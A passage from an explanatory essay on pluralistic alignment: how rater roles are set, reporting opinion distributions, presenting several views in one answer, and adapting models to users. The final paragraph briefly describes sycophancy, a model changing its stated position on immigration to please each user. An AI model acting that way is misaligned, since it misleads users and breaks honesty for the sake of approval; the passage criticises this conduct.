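Minority views can disappear when developers confuse these roles. They may recruit raters to represent the public, then discard outliers and average out disagreement as if the raters were only standing in for the designers. Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for separate qualities and deciding the raters' role for each one. That would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts in the final score.

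### Several views, or the user's own

A user who asks one question sees one sampled answer, and can't tell whether 90% of people or 10% would agree with it. Stating the percentages is more useful to someone who wants to know how opinion divides. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, which would decide differently if preferences split 90–10 than if they split 20–80. Jang and colleagues' tests also suggest that models are better at describing a distribution than at sampling from it.

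For contested questions, a model can present several views in one answer. Halpern and colleagues suggest collecting a reply from each model in their set and showing them all or merging them into a consensus statement. Every user then sees the minority's position, which sampling can't ensure. But the answer is longer and may not help someone who needs a decision. The developer has to choose which views to include and in what order, and giving a fringe view equal space can make it look more widely held than it is. A consensus statement is shorter but can hide the disagreement. The approach also doesn't work for every trait, since a reply to the presenter can hardly be both warm and blunt.

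Adapting to the user would satisfy both camps. It works best when users state a preference, because demographic background predicts individual taste poorly. But users could end up hearing only what they already believe. Halpern and colleagues keep their sets small partly to limit such echo chambers.

The risk depends on which traits adapt. A model that is blunt with people who ask for bluntness is doing what they want, but one that changes its position on immigration to suit each user is sycophantic by the definition used here, even if every user is pleased. A developer could let users choose the tone and length of replies while keeping factual claims the same for everyone. Advice falls between tone and fact, because whether the frightened manager should admit the fear to the team depends partly on the manager's values and partly on how the team is likely to react.
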